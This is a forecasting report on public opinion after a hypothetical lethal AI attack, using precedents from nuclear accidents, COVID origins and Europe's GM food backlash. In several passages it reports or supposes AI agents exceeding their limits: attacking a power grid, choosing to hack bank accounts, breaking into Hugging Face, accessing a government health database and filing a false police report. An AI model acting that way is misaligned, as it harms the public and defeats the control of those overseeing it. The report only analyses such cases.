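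Direct experience may also help people judge one company separately from others. InsideEVs reported on a survey that asked women whether they worried more about the safety of self-driving technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver. Where Waymo operated, 56% said they did, compared with 69% elsewhere. But Waymo may have chosen cities where people were already more open to the technology.

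### From minor failures to a lethal attack

Most of the experiments concerned clerical errors or unfair hiring. Readers learn that an algorithm is bad at its job when it miscalculates someone's benefits, but if AI agents shut down a power grid, people would learn that the agents were good at something dangerous. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study which found that people read too much into AI failures on tasks humans find easy and AI successes on tasks humans find hard. Shutting down a grid is hard for humans, so if AI agents did it, people might conclude that other AI systems could too. Blame could then spread further than it did in the benefits experiments.

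Distrust could also spread less after a real attack than it did in the experiments. The experiments gave participants little or no information about who had built the algorithm, so they had few reasons to single out a company. After a real attack, reporters would name the developer within hours and investigate its safety record for months. If they found that it had ignored warnings, people would have a reason to blame that company for the disaster.

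These effect sizes, such as the difference of 0.36 standard deviations in how likely people think an error is, can't be converted into percentage points of support for a ban on AI development. The Tempe crash gives a rough idea of how much fear of a whole category can rise, but it killed one person and involved a technology that hardly anyone had used.

### Choosing between a recall and a ban

A forecaster can base the forecast on one survey question, asked as soon as possible after the attack, about whether other companies' AI systems could do the same thing. If at least 60% say yes, the forecaster should mainly expect demands to halt the technology, such as a moratorium on AI agents. If 40% or fewer say yes, the forecaster should mainly expect demands to withdraw the system and punish its developer. Between those figures, the forecaster should give both outcomes substantial probability.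 Nobody has tested these cutoffs, so they are only a starting point.

Without a survey, the forecaster has to guess the answer from what the public is likely to hear:

- A cause specific to one company, such as a safeguard that it switched off or evidence that it hid, makes a recall more likely.
- Rivals that use the same underlying model, or train theirs in much the same way, make a ban more likely.
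- Rivals that require human approval for dangerous actions, and can show that they did so before the attack, make a recall more likely.
- A second incident involving a different company would make a ban much more likely, because people could no longer attribute the problem to one developer.

Suppose investigators trace the lethal grid cyberattack described earlier to one company's decision to save money by disabling a monitoring system. Most people would probably want that company punished and its agents withdrawn. If instead nobody could explain why the agents attacked the grid, and several other companies were selling very similar agents, people would be more likely to demand a halt to all such agents.

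Rival companies will say their systems are different. Longoni's participants accepted such a claim when the experimenters presented it as fact, but people may be less willing to believe a company with products to sell. Forecasters should give more weight to statements from regulators or independent investigators.

Many proposed laws will cover the whole industry even if the public blames only one company. The July 2026 break-in involved only OpenAI's agents, yet the AI Kill Switch Act would apply to every developer above its size thresholds. Such a bill is weak evidence that people want to ban AI, since its sponsors would let rivals keep operating as long as they could shut their systems down. A rise in the share of Quinnipiac respondents who want to stop AI development would be better evidence.

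## Disputes over the cause and the split between parties

People's demands after an attack depend on what they believe happened, and they may never agree on that. The fifth step in a forecast is to estimate how many people will accept each explanation and whether their beliefs will differ by party.

### Five accounts of the same attack

An attack like the grid shutdown described earlier, in which 400 people die, would probably prompt at least five explanations, each supporting a different response.

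| Account | Evidence that would support it | Demand it favors |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system acted on its own | Complete logs with no instruction to attack; similar behavior when investigators rerun the system | A halt to similar systems |
| A person directed it | Prompts, payments and account records that lead to that person | Prosecution, and limits on who can use powerful AI |
| A foreign state directed it | Intercepted messages; servers or code from that state's earlier attacks | Retaliation, and perhaps faster AI development at home |
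| The company was negligent | Internal messages and test results that warned of the danger; disabled safeguards | Damages, a recall, stricter safety rules |
| Someone exaggerated or staged it | Hospital records and death certificates that contradict the official toll | No new restrictions |

Negligence is compatible with any of the first three accounts, so a forecaster shouldn't make the five shares add up to 100%. The developer would hold most of the logs, which would give people who distrust AI companies a reason to doubt that evidence.

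Investigations take much longer than polls. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island reported after seven months, and American investigators took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash. Governments sometimes name a culprit sooner. The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures within a month, though some security researchers doubted it. Ukraine blamed Russia within days of a cyberattack on its electricity grid in December 2015, but American prosecutors didn't charge Russian officers over it until October 2020. Polls in the first weeks would therefore measure what people believe before most of the evidence exists.

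### Whom people blame before the evidence is in

People's first guess about the cause will probably depend on what they hear about the system's instructions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much the system and its user had each caused the losses. When the user had only asked for money and the system chose to steal it, participants rated the AI 80 on average and the user 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, they rated the user 82 and the AI 62.

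A system that chose its own goal and hacked the accounts to gain influence scored about the same as one that chose criminal means to achieve the user's goal. The public may therefore care less than AI researchers do about whether a system was seeking power or recklessly carrying out a task.

Another experiment added a developer that had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. The AI's ratings hardly changed, while the user's fell. When the user's instruction was innocent, the developer's ratings were about as high as the AI's. A company can't expect to clear its name by saying its system acted on its own, because people can blame both the company and the system.

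People may answer differently when they have to divide the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases such as a data loss and a fake kidnapping, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself. They were then told that an AI system can't legally bear fault. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed it. The victims in these stories had made mistakes of their own, so people would be less likely to blame those who froze in a blackout. But they could easily blame a utility that had given an AI agent access to its controls.

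### Union Carbide's sabotage account

In December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and the toxic gas that escaped killed thousands of people. An Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant. One explanation was that the water had leaked in while workers were washing pipes. By 1986, Union Carbide said that a disgruntled worker had deliberately connected a hose to the tank. A consultant working for the company argued this in 1988, citing a missing pressure gauge and altered records.

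Prosecutors never charged anyone with sabotage. The sabotage account also did not explain why the tank's refrigeration unit was switched off, or why neither the scrubber, which should have neutralized escaping gas, nor the flare tower, which should have burned it, was ready to handle the leak. Even if a saboteur let the water in, a better-run plant might have contained the consequences.

Union Carbide paid $470 million in a settlement in 1989, and in 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former employees of its subsidiary of causing death by negligence. The company's sabotage claim prevented neither outcome, but Union Carbide never withdrew it, and people were still arguing about the cause decades later. An AI company could make a similar claim much faster, probably within days, by saying that a hacker had tricked its system into attacking. That might not end the anger at the company, because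 people could accept that there was a hacker and still ask why the system was so easy to trick.

### How nuclear accidents divided Americans

The same accident can make one group more afraid of a technology and another less afraid. *Partisan amplification of risk* (Yeo, Cacciatore and colleagues, 2014) compared nationally representative samples of American adults surveyed before and after Fukushima. Conservatives saw nuclear power as less risky after the disaster. According to a summary in Boscarino (2016), *Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?*, perceived risk rose dramatically among liberals and slightly among moderates. The differences were much larger among people who followed the coverage closely, perhaps because they chose outlets that suited their views or noticed different parts of the same reports.

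*The impact of accident attention, ideology, and environmentalism on American attitudes* (2014) studied the same accident using three waves of an American online panel, conducted in early 2010, after that year's Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and just after Fukushima. It tested whether the effect of paying attention to the accident depended on people's politics and environmental views. Such a pattern would be evidence of motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge information by whether it fits what one already believes.

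Boscarino tested whether reminders of nuclear accidents affect views of nuclear power. The Marist Poll interviewed 2,544 American adults in 2015 and split them into four groups. One group answered questions about nuclear power with no introduction. The others first heard about Fukushima, either alone or with a comparison to Chernobyl or Three Mile Island. The reminders had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. Among Republicans, 64.5% called nuclear power safe without a reminder and 75.1% with one. Among Democrats, the share was 46.5% without a reminder and 43.4% with one. Neither difference was statistically significant, and independents' answers were about the same either way.

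Republicans also held stronger views when given a reminder. With one, 49.1% strongly supported nuclear power and 15.9% strongly opposed it, compared with 34.7% and 11.9% without one. The share who mildly opposed it was about half as large.

The result doesn't establish that disasters make Republicans like a technology, because the introduction also told people that some consider nuclear power "a reliable, domestic source of energy". The first group never heard that argument, which could have persuaded Republicans on its own. The introduction also reminded people of old accidents, the latest of them four years earlier, and reactions in the week of a disaster could differ.

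The nuclear studies show that a modest national shift can hide a large split between parties. Suppose two parties each make up 40% of the public and independents make up 20%. One party moves 20 points against AI, the other moves 10 points in its favor, and independents move 5 points against it. The national shift is 0.4 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 points against AI, while the gap between the parties changes by 30 points.

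### The origin of COVID-19

The dispute over whether the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory in China is the closest precedent for a disaster with a contested technological cause. It began before most Americans had seen any evidence. In mid-March 2020, Pew Research Center's *Nearly three-in-ten Americans believe COVID-19 was made in a lab* (2020) found that 37% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats thought someone had created the virus in a laboratory. A quarter of adults weren't sure where it came from.

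President Trump began asserting in April, without providing evidence, that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory. YouGov found in May that 72% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats believed it. The table adds later figures, through May 2025, from YouGov (2023), Mahoning Matters' *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?*, two Fox News polls, and one poll by Politico and Harvard, whose party figures come from The Week.

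| Date | Poll | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Pew | 37% | 21% | 16 |
| May 2020 | YouGov | 72% | 33% | 39 |
| May–June 2021 | YouGov | 77% | 43% | 34 |
| June 2021 | Politico-Harvard | 59% | 52% | 7 |
| 2021 | Fox News | 79% | 41% | 38 |
| March 2023 | YouGov | 85% | 53% | 32 |
| 2023 | Fox News | 82% | 41% | 41 |
| May 2025 | YouGov | 81% | 40% | 41 |

Trump's claim probably caused some of the jump from 16 to 39 points in two months. *Political identity and risk politics*, a study of views on the pandemic, argues that political leaders can easily turn a risk into a partisan issue because people already use party as a shortcut. Part of the jump may also come from a difference in wording between the polls. Pew asked whether someone had created the virus in a laboratory, while YouGov asked whether it had originated in one, which also covers a natural virus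 that escaped during research.

Wording may also explain the odd Politico-Harvard result. Its gap between the parties was 7 points, while YouGov's was 34 in the same summer, a difference far too large to be chance. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Democrats believe COVID-19 originated in Wuhan lab* reported that the result surprised the pollster, Robert Blendon, who had expected Democrats to reject a claim that Trump and conservative media had promoted. He suggested that President Biden's request for an intelligence investigation had made the claim more credible. In YouGov's polls, the share of Democrats who believed it rose from 33% to 43% after that request.

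Democrats' later shifts are harder to interpret. In YouGov's polls, Democratic belief in the lab-leak theory was at 53% in 2023 and back at 40% in 2025, a month after the Trump White House launched a website declaring that the virus came from a laboratory. The fall would fit a public that follows its own party's leaders and reacts against the other party's. But Fox News found no change among Democrats between 2021 and 2023, so the earlier rise may be partly an artifact of YouGov's samples.

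Republicans and Democrats had also heard different amounts about each theory. In a Morning Consult survey, 46% of Republicans had heard a lot about the laboratory theory and 23% about animal origin. About a third of Democrats had heard a lot about each.

Official findings didn't settle the dispute over COVID's origin. According to GZERO Media's *Lessons from the COVID lab-leak fiasco*, three years into the pandemic the FBI favored a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy did so with low confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored natural transmission, also with low confidence. By May 2025, 60% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, had little or no trust in what the government said about the origin.

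Belief that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory had surprisingly little effect on research for several years. In *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory*, the conservative campaign group America's New Majority Project predicted in 2023 that this belief would make people more likely to support a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, but it offered no polling on the ban itself. Florida banned such research that year, but no national ban followed, even though two-thirds of Americans thought the leak theory was definitely or probably true. In May 2025, Trump signed an order that cut off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries and suspended federally funded work of this kind until officials had written stricter rules.

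Restrictions therefore came five years after the pandemic began, from a president whose party had long believed in the leak. This is only one case, and the public was also arguing about masks, vaccines and school closures. Still, it suggests that when the cause of a disaster is disputed, many people can believe one explanation for years before the government acts on it, and that a demand may not be met until the party that supports it holds power.

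### The parties on AI

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that AI made them more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that the gap had closed by June 2025. Concern among Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 to 51%, while concern among Republicans had fallen 9 points since 2023, to 50%. These changes largely canceled out, so the national figure barely moved between 2023 and 2025.

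By 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow reported, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. A 2026 Fox News poll found that 61% of Democrats had an unfavorable view of AI, while 53% of Republicans had a favorable one.

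These questions differ from Pew's, so they can't show exactly how far the parties moved after 2025. The best evidence of a reversal comes from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), which repeated two questions from 2024.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
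| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which is the obvious explanation for the first row. Opinion of companies changed in the same direction. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Personal experience doesn't seem to explain the change, because Democrats use AI more. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used it at work at least weekly in late 2025. If the gap depends on which party holds the White House, it could reverse again after the next change of president, so a forecast for 2029 shouldn't simply carry forward the 2026 figures.

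The parties do agree on some goals. Labow reported that similar shares of Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI and protecting workers. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. When asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said they trusted neither.

### Whether a disaster would unite or divide the parties

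That agreement is one reason to expect the parties to unite. An AI system that killed hundreds of people would violate a goal both parties share, and neither party has committed its voters to defending AI. Members of both had already sponsored shutdown bills after the July 2026 break-in. Americans have also rallied across party lines before. Gallup's approval rating for President George W. Bush rose from 51% just before the September 11 attacks to 90% two weeks later, which required most Democrats to change their minds. But they were supporting a president against a foreign enemy, and after an AI attack the only enemy might be an American company.

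The nuclear studies and the COVID-19 dispute are evidence for a split between the parties, and so is the political situation in late 2026. The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Democrats could blame a lethal attack on that policy, and Republicans would have a reason to blame a hacker or a foreign state instead. The parties could split this way without anyone liking AI more than before, because both could be angry but disagree about whom to blame.

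We can test the two forecasts against a case in which the disaster affects both parties equally. If 30% of the people in each party who don't yet say AI is moving too fast switched, which is the central switching rate, the AP-NORC shares would rise from 76% to 83% among Democrats and from 54% to 68% among Republicans. The gap would shrink from 22 points to 15 only because there were more Republicans left to persuade. A gap well below 15 would therefore be evidence that the disaster had brought the parties together, while a gap above 22 would mean that it had divided them. A fall in the Republican share would match the pattern that Yeo and colleagues found among conservatives after Fukushima.

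The most useful early sign of unity or division is whether leaders of both parties name the same cause in the first week. Unity is also more likely if the president criticizes the developer, if Congress sets up a joint investigation, and if similar shares of Republicans and Democrats say in the first polls that they don't yet know what happened. Signs of division include a party leader blaming a foreign state before investigators have reported, conservative and liberal outlets focusing on different suspects, and arguments over whether officials have inflated the death toll.

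If leaders agree on the cause in the first week, a reasonable starting guess is a 25% chance that the party gap on restricting AI will be wider six months after the attack than it was before. If they don't, a reasonable guess is 70%. No data set supports these exact figures, which are based on how quickly the party gap over COVID-19 opened and how little it narrowed over five years of further evidence.

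Pollsters should ask who or what caused the attack before they ask about restrictions, report the answers by party, and repeat the question after three months. If they ask only about restrictions, a forecaster can't tell a Republican who thinks AI is safe from one who blames China.

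## How Europe came to reject genetically modified food

Europe turned against genetically modified (GM) food in the late 1990s, although no disaster had involved it. Mad cow disease, an epidemic that spread through cattle feed, had frightened people. The sixth step in a forecast is to judge when fear becomes a demand to ban a whole technology. This case shows that the ban may target a technology that didn't cause the harm, whereas countries that gave up nuclear power were reacting to nuclear accidents.

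### From mad cow disease to modified soybeans

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British officials acknowledged the first cases in November 1986 and soon found that contaminated feed was spreading it. The Ministry of Agriculture had to protect consumers and also promote the food industry, and van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000* that it failed at both. Its officials realized early on that BSE might infect humans. For over a year they withheld what they knew from most doctors and scientists, and farmers went on selling visibly sick cattle for food until 1988.

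In May 1990, the British government's scientific advisers told it that nobody could rule out a risk to humans. On June 7, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, told Parliament that there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe". Gummer also fed a hamburger to his four-year-old daughter to make the point, as Ansell and Vogel recount in *The Contested Governance of European Food Safety*.

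On March 20, 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably infected humans after all. The human form of the disease had killed 77 people by October 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, and 137 by the mid-2000s. An official inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. Hansard (2000), the record of parliamentary debates, quotes the inquiry's finding that the public "felt that they had been betrayed".

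Two weeks after the announcement, the European Commission authorized imports of soybeans that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive a weedkiller. The first shipments arrived that November, and the environmental group Greenpeace launched a campaign against them across Europe. Exporters had mixed the modified beans with ordinary ones, so Greenpeace could ask why shoppers had no choice about eating them. The French newspaper *Libération* had already linked the beans to BSE with the front-page headline "Beware of mad soya!"

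The Commission made matters worse in December by approving Bt176, a corn that produces its own insecticide, although France was the only member state willing to vote for it. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned the corn within three months, though Italy soon lifted its ban. France then refused to let its own farmers grow it. It allowed them to in November 1997, but its highest administrative court suspended the permission a year later. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) argues that these contradictory decisions did more to start the French controversy than any change in public opinion.

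### The supermarkets and the halt on approvals

Britain, where BSE had done the most harm, was slower to react. At the end of 1996, a clearly labeled GM tomato paste was selling well at two supermarket chains. In August 1998, a scientist, Arpad Pusztai, said on television that a GM vegetable had harmed animals in tests, but there was still little public debate that October.

The change came in February 1999, when Greenpeace organized a joint statement by scientists who deplored the way Pusztai had been treated. GM food then stayed in the news for months. Environmental activists joined the traditional Townswomen's Guild in calling for a five-year freeze, and Prince Charles listed his fears in a popular newspaper. By July, 40 months after the BSE announcement, many calls from customers had led three major supermarket chains to remove GM ingredients from their own brands and then from everything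 they sold. Most other large food retailers followed. A forecaster who stopped watching a year after that announcement would have concluded that Britain had accepted GM food.

The European Union (EU) had approved no new GM crops since April 1998. On June 25, 1999, France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would suspend further approvals. The declaration did not change the law. The Commission had overridden most governments on Bt176 and could have tried to do so again, but it left the applications pending.

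The halt lasted until May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a GM sweet corn under stricter labeling rules. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained about it to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay, but did not decide whether GM food was safe. The ruling had little effect on what Europeans ate, because food companies were avoiding ingredients that would have required a GM label. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the growing of approved GM crops without proving that the crops were dangerous. Seventeen countries and parts of two others did so within months.

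Even so, the rejection was never complete. Spain kept growing GM corn, and European farmers kept feeding their animals imported GM soybeans, which they would have struggled to replace. When people say "Europe banned GM food", they mean that supermarkets took it off their shelves, the EU gave no new approvals for six years, and some countries banned growing GM crops.

The EU has relaxed its rules for newer techniques that edit a plant's own genes. The new law creates two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding are exempt from most GM rules, but their seed must be labeled. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment and authorization, and member states can ban farmers from growing them.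 Parliament approved the law on June 17, 2026. It took effect on July 16, but most of it will apply only from July 17, 2028, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026).

Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the new rules the most radical change to the EU's GM regulation in three decades. They ease restrictions on some plants made with new genomic techniques, but the lighter category excludes plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce known insecticides. The soybeans and corn that arrived in 1996 had these traits, and the restrictions on those crops remain in place.

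### Whether mad cow disease explains the rejection

The usual explanation is that BSE destroyed Europeans' trust in regulators just before those regulators had to vouch for GM food. Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* calls BSE the "chief culprit" in a loss of faith in science. French research covered in Times Higher Education's *Getting to the root of European opposition to GMOs* (2003) also stressed the timing, but cited a contaminated blood scandal and growing distrust of agribusiness as well.

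The BSE announcement may have lowered British support for GM food, but about half of Britons still supported it half a year later, in the fall of 1996, according to the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. Much of the later decline came with the campaigns against GM food. British support dropped to a little over a third in 1999, recovered to nearly half in 2002, dropped again in 2005 and was about 44% in 2010. In France, support went from just over 40% in 1996 to under 30% in 1999 and about 16% in 2010. In Spain, it went from about two-thirds in 1996 to about a third in 2010. Across the EU in 2010, 23% of people agreed that the development of GM food should be encouraged and 61% disagreed.

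Marris and colleagues reject the explanation outright. They held focus groups in five countries and found that participants often mentioned BSE, but alongside many other scandals. Participants described the officials' behavior as ordinary and expected more of the same with GM food, so Marris and colleagues concluded that BSE hadn't destroyed people's trust, because they had never had any. This seems too strong. The groups met from 1998 onward, when people who had lived through the scandal could easily have forgotten how much they used to trust the government. A more cautious reading is that BSE gave people a vivid reason to discount official assurances, which mattered once somebody gave them a reason to worry about GM food.

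Campaigners had been preparing to do that since the 1980s. The German Greens entered parliament in 1983, and their campaign against genetic engineering helped bring about a national law on it in 1990. Greenpeace was able to act as soon as the soybeans arrived, even though it had no GM disaster to point to. This supports Elmore's view that preparation decides whether an event persuades anyone. But Germany had the longest history of organized opposition, and its debate between 1997 and 2000 was calmer than Britain's or France's, perhaps because Germans had already argued the matter out. Organization seems to have been necessary for the backlash but not to have determined its size.

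Competition between supermarkets helps explain how quickly Europe rejected GM food. Once one chain could advertise food without GM ingredients, its rivals had little to gain by keeping them, because ordinary soybeans and corn were easy to find and shoppers saw no advantage in the modified kind. German chains changed their policy after reading about refusals in other countries. British chains, though, dropped GM ingredients after months of hostile media coverage, so they spread and prolonged the backlash but didn't start it.

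The claim that Europe rejected GM food to protect its farmers is the weakest of the rival explanations. The halt kept out some American corn, and farmers' unions in France and Italy joined the campaigns, but Europe kept importing soybeans for animal feed, which was the larger trade. According to IRGC (2018), an organization that studies how governments handle risk, many farmers wanted GM crops but held back because they feared losing European buyers. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that the main European farm lobby called the 2026 law a "landmark decision" when Parliament approved it.

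The lack of a visible benefit is a better-supported explanation. The soybeans and corn helped farmers control weeds and insects but offered nothing to the people who ate them. *Biotechnology and the European public*, which analyzed the Eurobarometer of November 1999, found that opposition to GM food had grown while people still supported medical uses of the same science. It concluded that people won't accept the risks of a biotechnology if they see no real benefit or have moral objections. A general collapse of trust in science should have reduced support for the medical uses too. The British tomato paste also fits this explanation, since it was cheaper than its competitors and shoppers could choose not to buy it.

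### Why the United States didn't follow

The lack of a benefit to shoppers can't by itself explain why Europeans rejected genetically modified food, because Americans got no more benefit from GM soybeans and still ate them. By 2000, about half of the soybeans and a quarter of the corn that American farmers planted were genetically modified.

Americans had scares about GM crops too. In 1999 a laboratory study found that pollen from insect-resistant corn harmed monarch butterfly larvae. Raeburn (2000) notes in *Genetically Modified Foods* that farmers had by then planted such corn across the grain belt. The following year, StarLink, a GM corn that regulators had approved only for animals because it might cause allergies, turned up in taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 products, but other GM crops stayed on the American market, while opponents in Europe won something close to a ban.

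*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* points out that in the 1980s Americans had more confrontational regulatory politics than Europeans, trusted officials less and were more skeptical about new technologies, so Europe's rejection of GM food can't be explained simply by a more cautious public. Marris and colleagues attribute much of the difference between Europe and the United States to how the two systems classified the crops. European law singled out the technique of genetic modification, so every GM crop belonged to one legal category and needed its own approval. American agencies looked mainly at the finished product and treated most GM crops much like other crops. This gave European opponents a series of votes to contest, while American opponents had no single decision that could have stopped the technology.

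The comparison can't separate the effect of this legal difference from that of BSE, because only Europe had both. But it shows that a backlash in one market can restrict a technology elsewhere. In 2004, Monsanto dropped its plans for GM wheat in North America. Many farmers there feared that Europe and Japan would not buy it, according to RAND's *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004). This would apply less to AI, because a company can withdraw a chatbot from one country and keep selling it in others, whereas grain from many farms is shipped together.

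### Conditions for a blanket ban

These comparisons suggest six conditions that make a ban on a whole technology more likely. The conditions come mostly from one case, so they are better used as a checklist than as a formula.

| Condition | GM food in Europe | AI in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People doubt those who vouch for its safety | Met, through BSE and other scandals | Largely met: most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies |
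| Opponents have a demand ready | Met since the 1980s | Met for superintelligence and new models |
| Law and public opinion treat it as one thing | Met: one legal category | Partly met: fear spreads between systems, but most bills cover only the most powerful ones |
| Users see no benefit and have no choice | Met for soybeans and corn | Not met for chatbots; closer to being met for agents that run a power grid |
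| Officials can stop it by doing nothing | Met: every crop needed approval | Mostly not met: no federal statute requires a license to train a model |
| Companies can drop it cheaply | Met for supermarkets | Not met: AI is the developers' main product, and many other businesses rely on it |

The condition on trust works differently for AI because the industry's executives have talked about catastrophe for years, whereas the British ministry assured the public that beef was safe. The nearest equivalent to the hamburger would be an official or chief executive assuring the public that a particular system was safe shortly before it killed people. A forecaster should look for such statements immediately after an attack, because news programs will replay them within hours.

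The condition about approvals is the most likely to change after a disaster. Suppose Congress responds to the lethal grid attack by requiring a federal license for every powerful new model. Supporters might see this as an alternative to a ban, and AI companies might accept it for that reason. But a regulator could then halt development simply by not acting on applications, as the European Commission did after 1998. A licensing law should therefore raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a later moratorium, even if nobody who voted for the law wanted one.

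The main obstacle to banning everything called AI is that many people would lose something useful to them at work or at home. Narrower demands can avoid this obstacle, and the most prominent current ones do.

### Current demands to halt AI

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Under the statement, the ban would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. By the institute's count, more than 15,000 people signed on launch day, and about 134,000 had signed by June 2026. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signatories including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the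 right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

The statement's 134,000 signatures are few for a worldwide petition and don't measure public opinion. The statement is useful to forecasters for the range of people who signed it and for its wording, which a legislator could copy into a bill the day after a disaster. It also wouldn't require anyone to give up a product, because nobody sells superintelligence yet. Senator Sanders's proposed ban has the same advantage.

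On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They argue under California's unfair competition law that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including computer systems. The nonprofits also say they have had to divert money and staff to deal with the threat.

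Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July break-in at Hugging Face. It then lists smaller incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, such as gaining access to an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. Much of the case rests on the companies' own statements. The complaint quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. It took an inquiry to reveal what officials had privately known in the BSE scandal, but after an AI disaster, much of the equivalent evidence would already be in a court file.

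The suit could win a halt without a majority in Congress, much as the GM campaigners won one through the approval system. That seems unlikely while the incidents remain small, because a judge would have to freeze the work of five of the largest AI developers over harm that has mostly not happened yet. Hundreds of deaths would give the judge a stronger reason to act. Even a complete victory would bind only the defendants, leaving Chinese developers and smaller American companies free to continue. Existing chatbots would also keep running, so the average user would lose very little by supporting the suit.

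Each British supermarket chain could drop GM ingredients on its own and hope to gain customers, but an AI company that halted development alone would lose ground to its rivals. It would want them to halt too, and an agreement among competitors can break antitrust law. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of agreeing to slow down at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Companies that wanted to pause after a disaster might therefore ask the government to order it.

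A forecast should split "support for a ban on AI" into at least three questions: whether to prohibit superintelligence, whether to halt new models, and whether to withdraw systems already in use. The 30% who chose stopping in Quinnipiac's September poll were answering something close to the question about new models. After a lethal attack, prohibiting superintelligence would probably win the largest majority, and withdrawing everything would have the least support. The order could change for the type of system that carried out the attack, since people who had just lived through a blackout would have reason to want AI agents removed from the power grid.

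## Activist groups and who can mobilize after a disaster

Opinion polls are a poor guide to how many people would protest after a disaster. In 1987, a year after Chernobyl, opposition to nuclear power was stronger in the Netherlands than in West Germany. Yet West Germans had responded to the accident with blockades and mass demonstrations, while the few Dutch rallies drew a few dozen people.

### Grievance, organization and opportunity

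One explanation of protest is that a harm that arrives without warning gives people a new reason to protest. The sociologist Edward Walsh, who studied the communities around Three Mile Island, wrote about these "suddenly imposed grievances" in 1981. He documented a strong increase in anti-nuclear protest there after the accident.

The main rival explanation is resource mobilization theory. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, argued that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to support a movement if it is well organized and has money and allies. The related theory of political opportunity stresses conditions outside the movement that make protest likely to succeed, such as divided elites or a pending decision. Under either theory, the disaster itself matters less than which groups are ready to mobilize around it.

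Three Mile Island fits both explanations, because the accident drew people to a rally that an existing group organized. The Clamshell Alliance, which was already fighting a reactor in New Hampshire, planned the Boston rally only two days ahead, and The Harvard Crimson reported that 2,500 people came. The local group Three Mile Island Alert was also founded in 1977, two years before the accident, according to its *Press Packet*.

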